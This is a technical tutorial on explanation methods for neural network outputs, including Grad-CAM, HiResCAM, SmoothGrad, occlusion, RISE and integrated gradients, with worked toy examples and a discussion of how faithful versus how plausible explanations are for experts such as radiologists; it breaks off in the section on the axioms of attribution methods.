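# Explaining a deep network's output with Grad-CAM, LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, and what the explanations offer expert users

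## What a network computes and what can be asked about its output

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that tries to show people why a system produced its output. The problem is older than deep learning. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to questions in medicine, engineering or geology and could print the chain of rules behind a conclusion. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) reports that developers often found these printouts hard to interpret and that subject experts found them largely unintelligible. A deep neural network has no chain of rules to print. Its output comes from a long calculation with a very large number of unnamed fitted constants.

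Most of the field's research over the past decade has therefore gone into post hoc explanation (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024, *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*). A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on the network after training. For an image, the result is usually a heat map, or saliency map, whose colours mark the regions that the output supposedly depended on. For a loan application, it is a list of the fields on the form with a number beside each. Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are all procedures of this kind. The intended readers of these explanations include radiologists, fraud analysts and credit officers, who are responsible for their decisions whatever the machine recommended.

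### From input to score

A network is a function. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) writes the network's input as a list of numbers x = (x1, ..., xN) and its output as a list S1(x), ..., SC(x), with one number for each class. For a chest X-ray, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the classes might include pneumonia and a collapsed lung. The number for a class is its score, either before or after the final step that converts the outputs to probabilities. The explanations discussed here concern one score for one input, such as why a particular X-ray scored 0.9 for pneumonia.

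Between input and score lie the layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple non-linear function φ. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, give the general formula, which for three layers is

f(x) = W3 φ(W2 φ(W1 x + b1) + b2) + b3

where training sets the weights W and the constants b. A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It turns −3 into 0 and leaves 3 as it is. Without φ the three layers would collapse into one weighted sum and anyone could read the explanation off its weights, so the difficulty of explaining a network begins with this small kink.

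The gradient of a score S is the list of its slopes, one for each input. The slope ∂S/∂xi is the rate at which the score changes when xi changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Software computes all the slopes in one pass by working backwards from the score and multiplying the slopes of each layer. At a ReLU, the slope is 1 if the unit's input is positive and 0 if it is negative, so a unit with a negative input passes no gradient back.

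Networks for images often contain convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The resulting grid of values is the filter's feature map, and its values are high wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. Later layers take earlier feature maps as input, so their filters can respond to larger and more complicated shapes, usually on a coarser grid. Grad-CAM depends on the fact that feature maps roughly preserve position. For example, a high value at the top left of a late feature map comes from somewhere around the top left of the image.

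### Four questions that all pass for "why"

An attribution is a number assigned to each input feature for its part in one score. Wang and colleagues point out that the score alone does not determine these numbers, because there are as many unknowns as features and only one prediction to match. Something else has to narrow the choice. The natural candidate is the question one wants answered, and there are at least four such questions.

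| Question | What the method computes | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| How does the score react to a small change? | The slope of the score at this input | Gradient maps; Grad-CAM, with slopes taken at a late layer's feature maps |
| What happens if one removes a part? | The score with the part minus the score without it | Occlusion; SHAP, averaged over combinations of features |
| How does the difference from a baseline divide among the features? | Attributions that add up to that difference | Integrated gradients; DeepLIFT; SHAP |
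| Which simple rule imitates the network near this input? | The weights of a simple fitted model | LIME |

Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to show how much the answers can differ, even without a network. Let the capital after ten years be C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the sums put into two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second. Now suppose the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. Of the final $115,000, the first investment accounts for $105,000 and the second for $10,000. This reverses the ranking, but both rankings are correct because the slopes measure the effect of investing another dollar, while the dollar amounts measure what each investment contributed relative to a baseline of investing nothing.

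Of the four questions, the one about removal seems the most concrete. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 existing methods into a removal scheme and traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases alike in everything but one circumstance. A network trained on whole images cannot take an image with a hole in it, so the hole has to be filled, perhaps with grey, a blur or values drawn from other images, and the filling also affects the score. Wang and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell how much of a drop in the score comes from losing the feature and how much from the odd-looking input. The size of the hole matters too. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of one photograph with grey squares of several sizes, the map concentrated on the main subject only with the bigger squares.

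A method that divides a difference in score among the input features needs a baseline, a reference input to measure the difference from. Its attributions then satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. The baseline is part of the question, since "why did this applicant score 0.3?" is incomplete until we say what the applicant is being compared with. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which presents DeepLIFT, leaves the choice of baseline to the user's knowledge of the subject. For handwritten digits it uses an all-zero image, because that is the background of the digit images. For DNA it uses the expected frequencies of the four letters, or shuffled copies of the same sequence.

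The surrogate question asks for a model simple enough to read, usually a weighted sum, that behaves like the network in the neighbourhood of one input. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put it as a minimisation:

ĝ = argmin over g in G of E[ ℓ(f, g, x0, ξ) ]

Here f is the network, G the class of simple models, x0 the input, ξ a random alteration of it, and ℓ a measure of how badly a model g in G mimics f on the altered input. The distribution of ξ determines what counts as near x0, and an explanation can be best only for a specified neighbourhood. Han and colleagues prove that however well g fits one neighbourhood, there is another on which its worst error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any model in G could achieve over all inputs.

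In the same paper, Han and colleagues show that eight methods, including plain gradients, occlusion, integrated gradients, LIME and one version of SHAP, all fit a linear model near the input, but use different neighbourhoods and measures of misfit. Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT do not fit this scheme. The four questions in the table are therefore less separate mathematically than they are in ordinary speech. The methods still give different numbers for the same prediction. Since their promoters all claim to find the features that are "important" for a prediction, Bordt and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot all be formalising the same idea of importance. The argument seems right, though it is more an objection to the word than to the numbers. A slope has an exact meaning, but it becomes misleading when someone labels it "importance" and a reader takes it for the share of the output due to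 that feature.

All four questions are about the network, not the patient or the borrower. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". A network can predict well from a proxy for the real cause, and a perfect explanation of its output would then identify the proxy rather than the cause.

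### Faithfulness and plausibility

Any answer can be judged by its faithfulness and its plausibility. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. They complain that researchers often confuse the two.

A chest X-ray example shows how they differ. Networks trained to detect pneumonia can also learn to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) found that networks exploited differences in pneumonia rates between hospital systems, more so when the differences were larger, and did poorly on X-rays from elsewhere. Suppose such a network has come to rely on the small lettered marker that one hospital's technicians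 place in the corner of the film. The marker is a spurious cue because it predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on whether the lungs are infected. A patient arrives with a cloudy patch in the right lung, and the network gives a pneumonia score of 0.9 based on the marker alone.

A heat map that highlights the marker is faithful but quite implausible, and a radiologist might well dismiss it as a software fault. She would probably accept a map that highlights the cloudy patch, which is plausible but unfaithful. Accepting it would do no harm on this film, because the patient does have pneumonia, but it would lead to harm on a later film that has the same marker and clear lungs.

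Asking radiologists whether a map looks right therefore measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Even if people make better decisions with an explanation than without it, the explanation may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat map marks random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the map does not show how the classifier works.

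They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies the network and so will always depart from it on some input. It is more useful to know how faithful a method is for a particular network and particular inputs. Researchers have not settled how to measure this. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, they still depend on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model.

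### Who is asking

How much each standard matters depends on what the person has to do next. A developer has to decide what to change in the network or its training data, and she can look at thousands of films and retrain. She needs the map that highlights the marker, and would be better off with no map than with a plausible one that leaves the marker out.

An auditor or regulator has to decide whether the system meets a standard. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) lists fairness, safety and privacy among the things they check. Auditors need faithful explanations as much as developers do, but a single film gives them little evidence because their findings have to hold across a population of cases.

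The expert user is trained in the subject of the decision, usually not in machine learning, and is responsible for the outcome. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) divides such operators by their duties. Some must approve every output before anyone acts on it, as a fraud analyst might with each flagged payment. Others watch the system run and can stop it. Both must follow the score when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. They need a faithful explanation to do this, but have little except its plausibility to judge it by. Preece and colleagues see a risk of confirmation bias when a map highlights just the features the expert hoped to see.

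The person affected, such as a patient or a refused borrower, wants to contest the decision or get a different one next time, and in some places the law supports the request. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) records the questions users ask AI systems, including why the prediction was not a different one and how to change the case to get a different prediction. None of the four questions above fully covers the second. Martens and colleagues contrast a list of the 100 most important features with telling the borrower that $200 more income would have secured the loan. Even if the list were entirely faithful, it could be of no use to the borrower.

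### A network small enough to work by hand

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate their paper with a tiny network that has two inputs and a single ReLU. It computes

f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

In a chest X-ray example, x1 and x2 can represent two findings, each 0 if absent and 1 if present, and f the pneumonia score. With neither finding, the ReLU receives 1 and returns 1, so the score is 0. With either finding alone, the ReLU receives 0 and returns 0, so the score is 1. With both, the ReLU receives −1 and returns 0, so the score is still 1. Shrikumar and colleagues call this saturation, because one finding already brings the score to its maximum and the second adds nothing. Such redundant evidence is common in practice, as when one stolen card sets off several fraud alarms.

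The input to explain is (1, 1), a film with both findings. The usual baseline is (0, 0), a film with neither. The score is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so the difference to explain is 1.

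## Gradient maps, occlusion and Grad-CAM

### Slopes at the pixels

The gradient is the cheapest explanation to compute, and researchers were drawing it as a heat map by 2013. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a classifier that is only a weighted sum of pixels, in which the size of a pixel's weight tells how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but very close to one particular image I0 a weighted sum approximates it:

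S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I0

The weights w are the slopes of the score at that image. A colour pixel has three, one each for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value. A bright spot on the map therefore marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, explain why dropping the gradient's sign can make sense for photographs. A white ball on a dark background gives positive gradients and a dark ball on a bright background gives negative ones, though both are equally good evidence of a ball. In the standard set of handwritten digits, the ink is always white, so the sign is informative. Chest X-rays are probably closer to the digits, since dense tissue normally appears light. A radiologist might well want to know whether making a patch whiter would raise or lower the pneumonia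 score.

Plain gradient maps of photographs look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues allow that the speckle may be true, because the network could really depend on scattered pixels. They suspect something else, namely that the slopes jump about over tiny distances. To check, they moved in small steps from one photograph to another that no person could tell from it. The network classified every step correctly, yet the slopes for a single pixel changed a great deal along the way. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map M, and averages over n noisy copies:

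SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise), with noise drawn from N(0, σ²)

Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. In 200 randomly chosen images, they found the smoothed maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients, meaning that the highlights fell on the object and not the background. They judged this by eye, so the result is evidence that the maps look plausible. It doesn't show that the maps are accurate, because an accurate map for a network that relied on the background would highlight the background.

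*AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that the noise SmoothGrad adds can push pixels outside the valid range. Adding noise to a white pixel, for example, can produce a value brighter than white, which no real image contains, and the gradients at such inputs enter the average. *AdaptGrad* calculates that almost every SmoothGrad map contains some noise as a result.

Guided backpropagation gets a cleaner picture by changing the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation lets a slope through a ReLU if the unit's input was positive. An earlier method, the deconvolutional network, ignores the input and lets the slope through if the slope is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, require both conditions. Suppose three units have inputs 2, −1 and 3, and the slopes arriving from above are −4, 5 and 6. Ordinary backpropagation passes down −4, 0 and 6, the deconvolutional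 network passes 0, 5 and 6, and guided backpropagation passes 0, 0 and 6. Dropping the −4 loses the information that raising the first unit would lower the score. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not a true gradient. Guided backpropagation gives sharp pictures of fur, eyes and edges, but in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the picture for "cat" is almost the same as the picture for "dog". The method also fails the randomisation tests described later.

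### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion tests a prediction by covering parts of the image, so it needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Low probabilities mark the regions that the prediction depended on. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and the top prediction became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the feature map with the highest values in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering, but the class probability fell most when the square covered a wheel. High values in a feature map therefore don't prove that the class score depends on them, which is why Grad-CAM weights the maps before adding them up.

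Occlusion takes a lot of computing time because the network has to run once for each position of the covering square. A 64-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time over an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 21 positions in each direction, so one map takes 441 runs.

### Saturation and redundancy

For the film with two findings, where f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) and the input is (1, 1), gradients and occlusion both assign 0 to each finding, although the score is 1 and would be 0 if both were removed. The ReLU receives −1, so it passes no gradient back, and both slopes are 0. Removing either finding alone gives (0, 1) or (1, 0), which still scores 1, so the drop under occlusion is also 0.

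The two zeros have different causes. The gradient is zero because the score is saturated, so small changes no longer move it. This can also happen with a single finding x. If the score is 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the slope at x = 2 is 0. Occlusion detects this finding, because setting x to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0. Occlusion gives zero on the film with two findings because they are redundant, and either one alone is enough for the full score. A square large enough to cover both would produce the full drop of 1, but would not show how to divide it between them.

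SmoothGrad does little to fix saturation. On the film with two findings, the slopes become 1 only where x1 + x2 falls below 1. With 20% noise on each input, that happens in about one noisy copy in 5,000, so the slopes over fifty copies will almost always average to 0.

Covering many parts at once, in random combinations, does help with redundancy. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the image by a random mask Mi that darkens some areas and leaves others, run the network f on the result, and repeat with N masks. The value for a pixel λ is roughly the average score over the masks that left it visible:

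RISE(λ) = (1 / (N · E[M])) Σ f(I ⊙ Mi) · Mi(λ)

where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and E[M] is the average share of the image that a mask leaves visible. Petsiuk and colleagues draw each mask as a 7 × 7 grid of zeros and ones, blur it up to the size of the image and shift it at random, because switching single pixels off independently can upset a network in odd ways.

With the two findings, there are four equally likely masks. The network scores 0 when both findings are hidden and 1 otherwise. RISE gives each finding the average score over the masks that keep it, which is 1 for both. A third feature with no effect would get 0.75, the average over all four masks. RISE therefore picks out both findings, but only by their contrast with other features, and a reader who took 0.75 for a share of the output would be badly misled. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one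 network and 8,000 for another, and still got noisy maps for some images, especially those with objects of different sizes. But the method needs only the network's output, so it suits an auditor who cannot inspect the internals of a vendor's system.

### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM takes its slopes at the feature maps of a late layer and not at the pixels. It grew out of an earlier method for networks with a particular ending. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced class activation mapping, or CAM, for networks that average each of their last feature maps into a single number and then compute each class score as a weighted sum of those averages. The operation of averaging a whole map is known as global average pooling. If Ak is the k-th map, Z the number of its cells and wk the weight that the class gives to it, the score is

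S = Σk wk · (1/Z) Σij Ak_ij

apart from a constant. Since the order of the sums does not matter, one can add up the weighted maps first, and the grid Σk wk·Ak shows how much each position contributed to the score. Up to the constant and the factor 1/Z, CAM is simply the last step of the network's own arithmetic before the averaging.

Many networks of the time did not end this way, and converting one meant replacing its last layers and retraining it. For VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, the conversion raised the rate at which its top prediction was wrong from 30.38% to 33.40%. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, made the conversion unnecessary by using gradients in place of the weights wk. The procedure has six steps.

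1. Choose a class, and take its score y before the conversion to probabilities.
2. Choose a convolutional layer, usually the last, and note its feature maps A1, A2 and so on for this image.
3. Compute the slope of y with respect to every cell of every feature map.
4. Average the slopes over each map to get one weight per map: αk = (1/Z) Σij ∂y/∂Ak_ij.
5. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together, and replace negative totals by 0: L = ReLU(Σk αk·Ak).
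6. Enlarge L to the size of the image and lay it over the image in colour.

Step 1 uses the class's score before it is converted to a probability. The probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall, so its gradients would mix evidence for the class with evidence against the others. The ReLU in step 5 keeps only the places that count in favour of the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without it, the maps sometimes spread to other objects in the picture.

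Step 6 interpolates between the cells of the map, which makes it look finer than it is. In VGG-16 the last feature maps have only 14 × 14 cells. On a chest film 35 cm wide, each cell would cover a square 2.5 cm on each side, larger than many of the nodules a radiologist searches for. The real resolution is even lower, because the value in a cell depends on a part of the image wider than the cell. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph of bicycles in which the map misses the thin frames, and they attribute this to the map's resolution.

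An earlier layer would give a finer grid, but its filters respond to edges and textures that many classes share. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps located the object progressively worse as they used earlier layers. The "best looking" maps often came from the deepest convolutional layer, which is one reason it is the usual choice, though that reason is partly aesthetic. In a 200-layer network, the map changed little between most neighbouring layers and more where the grid size changed.

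Saturation also affects Grad-CAM. If the two-finding network took its inputs x1 and x2 from the averages of two feature maps, every slope in step 3 would be 0 for the film with both findings, and the Grad-CAM map would be blank.

### What the averaging hides

Step 4 is the questionable one. For example, a layer might have two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells. A1 is 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, and all its slopes are 0.5. A2 is 2 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. Its slope is 2 at the bottom right and −1 in the other three cells.

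The weights are 0.5 for A1 and (−1 − 1 − 1 + 2)/4 = −0.25 for A2. The Grad-CAM map is then 0.5 × 4 = 2 at the top left and −0.25 × 2 = −0.5 at the bottom right, which the ReLU turns into 0.

| Cell | A1 | Slope on A1 | A2 | Slope on A2 | Grad-CAM | Slope × value, summed over maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
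| Bottom right | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The last column gives a different result. If the score is a weighted sum of these cells, the slopes are the weights, and the score consists of 2 from the top left, 4 from the bottom right and a constant. Grad-CAM leaves out the bottom right, which contributed most. The three slopes of −1 caused this, although A2 is 0 in their cells, so those cells added nothing to the score. These slopes only mean that the pattern would have counted against the class if it had appeared in those cells. A network can easily learn this kind of dependence on location, for instance that a white patch suggests pneumonia in the lower lung but not where the heart normally lies.

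Selvaraju and colleagues also propose reversing the signs of the slopes to find regions that count against the class. In this example, the result would be misleading. The weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and the map highlights only the bottom right, so the best evidence for the class appears as evidence against it.

Draelos and Carin make this criticism in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020). Their replacement, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own slope, which gives the last column of the table. They prove that if a network has a single fully connected layer (one that takes a weighted sum of all the cells) after its last convolutional layer, HiResCAM shows exactly the terms that make up the score. Grad-CAM doesn't guarantee this. In a model for chest CT scans, they show two lung abnormalities for which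 Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps would have wrongly concluded that the model had learned a spurious cue.

How often this matters depends on how the network ends. With global average pooling, every cell of a feature map has the same slope, wk/Z, so averaging the slopes changes nothing, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same picture. Standard ResNets, GoogLeNets and DenseNets, three common families of image classifier, all end this way, so Draelos and Carin had to build variants of a ResNet and a DenseNet without the pooling to compare the methods. On those variants, Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true terms for all 20 classes of object they tested. HiResCAM's error was 0 throughout, as the proof already guaranteed. The proof doesn't apply to networks that end with several fully connected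 layers, such as VGG-16, so neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee there.

Averaging may help in those deeper cases. A slope that has come back through several ReLUs may fluctuate as pixel slopes do, and averaging over positions may steady it, as SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies of the image does. Selvaraju and colleagues prefer the average to the maximum because it is less sensitive to noise, although the two located objects about equally well in their test. People also like the maps that averaging produces. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps, with five workers judging each pair, and didn't say which method had made which map. For most classes, the workers judged Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, they called Grad-CAM's map the more focused in 80% of judgements and HiResCAM's in 13%.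 Averaging is therefore useful to someone who wants to find the sofa, but it can mislead someone who wants to know what the score depended on, because the extra coverage came from the method and not from the network.

Other variants weight the feature maps differently. Grad-CAM++ aims to cover several objects of the same class by replacing the plain average with a weighted one that counts only positive slopes. LayerCAM multiplies each cell by its own slope where the slope is positive, and it matches HiResCAM on the 2 × 2 example. Score-CAM doesn't use gradients. It enlarges each feature map into a mask, runs the network on the masked image and uses the resulting score as the map's weight. This takes one run per map, and there may be hundreds of maps.

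### The user experiments in the Grad-CAM paper

Besides presenting example images, Selvaraju and colleagues ran two experiments with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Both tested Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation picture. The map selects the region, and the picture supplies the fine detail, such as a cat's stripes.

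The first experiment tested whether people could tell which class an explanation was for. The researchers took photographs containing objects of exactly two categories and explained each category with four methods, producing 90 explanations per method. Forty-three workers chose which of the two categories each explanation depicted, with nine answers per explanation. They were right 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM. Combining the deconvolutional method with Grad-CAM raised its accuracy from 53.33% to the same 61.23%. Guessing would be right half the time, so people could learn next to nothing about the class from the fine-detail pictures alone. Adding Grad-CAM clearly helped, but workers still chose the wrong category nearly 40% of the time.

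The second experiment, on trust, compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, an older network that scored 69.20 on a standard accuracy measure against VGG-16's 79.09. Fifty-four workers saw an explanation from each network for the same image and rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 to +2. Both networks had given the correct answer on every image, so the workers could judge them only by their explanations. The workers favoured VGG-16 by 1.00 on average with guided backpropagation and by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

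Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the explanations help people trust the better network, and the results support this with some reservations. Guided backpropagation, whose pictures barely depend on the class, already produced most of the effect, so workers may have been responding to how tidy a picture looked. Because the networks were always right, the experiment could not show whether the explanations help people catch mistakes, which is what a radiologist or fraud analyst most needs from them. The workers were also not experts in what the networks were classifying.

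To test faithfulness, the paper compares its maps with occlusion maps over 2,510 images. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank all locations in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM's correlation is higher than guided backpropagation's but still weak. It is hard to tell whether this reflects a flaw in Grad-CAM or in the occlusion maps, because occlusion can miss redundant evidence.

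### Vision transformers

The description so far assumes a convolutional network. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its attention layers then update each list with information from the others, however far apart the patches are.

Pixel gradients, SmoothGrad and occlusion carry over to transformers without change. RISE does too, in principle, because it uses only inputs and outputs, as Petsiuk and colleagues point out, though they tested it on convolutional networks. Occlusion even becomes a little easier, since a transformer can run with some patches left out, which avoids having to choose a fill colour. A network trained only on complete images may still react oddly to missing patches.

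Grad-CAM needs adapting for transformers, which represent each image patch as a list of numbers. The lists can be arranged in the positions of their patches, in a 14 × 14 grid for an image 224 pixels wide. The first numbers of all the lists then form one feature map, the second numbers another, and so on. The formulas work as before, but their justification is weaker because a transformer's lists need not preserve position as feature maps do. Attention may have brought information from the opposite corner of the image, and the heat map will colour the place where it ended up.

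Many vision transformers compute the class scores from one extra list that belongs to no patch. After the final attention layer, the patch lists no longer affect the scores, so their slopes are all 0 and Grad-CAM gives a blank map. The user has to apply it before that layer. The attention weights, which some users draw as a heat map, are the same for every class in these networks, so they cannot explain why the score for pneumonia was high and the score for a collapsed lung low. The HiResCAM proof does not cover transformers.

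### What to record with a heat map

The same network can produce quite different heat maps of the same film under different settings, so a heat map in a patient's file or an audit report means little without the settings used to make it.

A reader of a Grad-CAM map first needs to know which class it explains. When Selvaraju and colleagues tested one network with a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for the answer "red" highlighted the red body and the map for "yellow" highlighted the yellow cap. Grad-CAM can produce a map for every class, including those to which the network gives almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat accurately, although the probability of that class was now about 6.5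 × 10⁻¹⁷. They present this as robustness, but it also means that a convincing map for pneumonia does not show that the network predicted pneumonia, so the score should be recorded with the class.

The record should also name the layer used for Grad-CAM and its variants. For other methods, it should give the equivalent settings, which are the size and colour of the square for occlusion, the amount of noise and number of copies for SmoothGrad, and the number of masks for RISE.

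Software usually rescales each map so that its highest value becomes 1 and gets the hottest colour. A map with a maximum of 0.002 then looks as emphatic as one with a maximum of 2, so colours cannot be compared between maps. In gradient maps, a few extreme pixels can also leave the rest of the picture almost black, which Smilkov and colleagues prevent by capping the values at the 99th percentile. Some methods multiply the gradients by the pixel values, which sharpens the picture but removes every pixel with a value of 0. If 0 stands for black, these methods cannot highlight a black ball on a white background.

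The last step, if someone turns the colours into an outline, is to apply a threshold. Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around the largest connected area above 15% of the maximum. In the 2 × 2 example, HiResCAM's values of 2 and 4 become 0.5 and 1 after stretching. A 15% threshold keeps both cells, but a 60% threshold keeps only the bottom right cell and drops a third of what the two cells added to the score.

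## Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

On the film with two findings, gradients and occlusion both give each finding an attribution of 0, although the pneumonia score is 1 with both findings and 0 with neither. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT divide that difference of 1 between the findings. The user chooses the baseline for both methods.

### Slopes along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and adds up the slopes on the way. At a fraction α of the distance, the network's input is x′ + α(x − x′). If the baseline is a black image, these inputs are copies of the photograph that brighten from black to normal. The attribution of feature i is

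IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα

The integral is the average slope along the line, and the factor in front of it is the distance the feature moved.

For the film with two findings, the points on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are (α, α). The input to the ReLU is 1 − 2α, which is positive on the first half of the line and negative on the second. The slope of the output with respect to each finding is therefore 1 up to α = 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so it averages 0.5. Each finding changes by 1, so its attribution is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the two attributions add up to the output difference of 1.

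All the credit in this example comes from the first half of the line, where the findings are faint. Large networks can behave similarly. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the score along the line for Inception V4, which classifies photographs. The score rose early and then flattened, so most of the attribution came from small values of α. The heat map therefore depends mainly on how the network responds to very dark copies of the photograph, which are probably unlike anything in its training data.

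### Checking the number of steps

Software approximates the integral by averaging the slope at m evenly spaced points:

IGi(x) ≈ (xi − x′i) × (1/m) Σk ∂S(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xi, for k = 1 to m

With five steps, the points are at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The slopes there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so each finding gets 0.4. The two attributions add up to 0.8 instead of the 1 that completeness requires, so five steps are too few.

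| Steps | Points with slope 1 | Attribution of each finding | Sum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 50 | 24 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 4% |
| 300 | 149 | 0.497 | 0.993 | 0.7% |

Ten steps do no better than five because one of the points falls on the kink at α = 0.5, where software normally takes the slope of a ReLU to be 0. Placing the ten points at the midpoints of their intervals would give exactly 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of the true difference, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to compare the two every time and to add steps if they disagree.

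The check detects some numerical errors but misses those that cancel, as when one attribution is too high and another is too low by the same amount. It also doesn't show whether the method divided the difference sensibly. If the difference is 1, attributions of 0.9 and 0.1 pass, and so do attributions of 0.5 and 0.5.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms, properties that any attribution method should have, to justify their way of dividing the difference. They had tried to compare methods by experiment, but could not tell whether a bad result came from the attribution method, the network or the odd images that the test created.

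| Axiom | Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and their scores differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution | Plain gradients, which give 0 to a saturated finding; guided backpropagation |
| Sensitivity (b) | A feature that the score does not depend on gets 0 | RISE values read as attributions, since a feature with no effect can get 0.75 |
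| Implementation invariance | Two networks that give the same score for every input get the same attributions | DeepLIFT and some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation |
| Linearity | If a score is a weighted sum of two networks' scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs | Maps that drop the sign or set negative values to 0 |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline | Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, whose values have no fixed total |

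Linearity matters when a hospital averages the scores of two networks. If a patch has an attribution of 0.4 in one network and −0.2 in the other, its attribution for the averaged score should be 0.1. Averaging maps of absolute values would give 0.3 instead.

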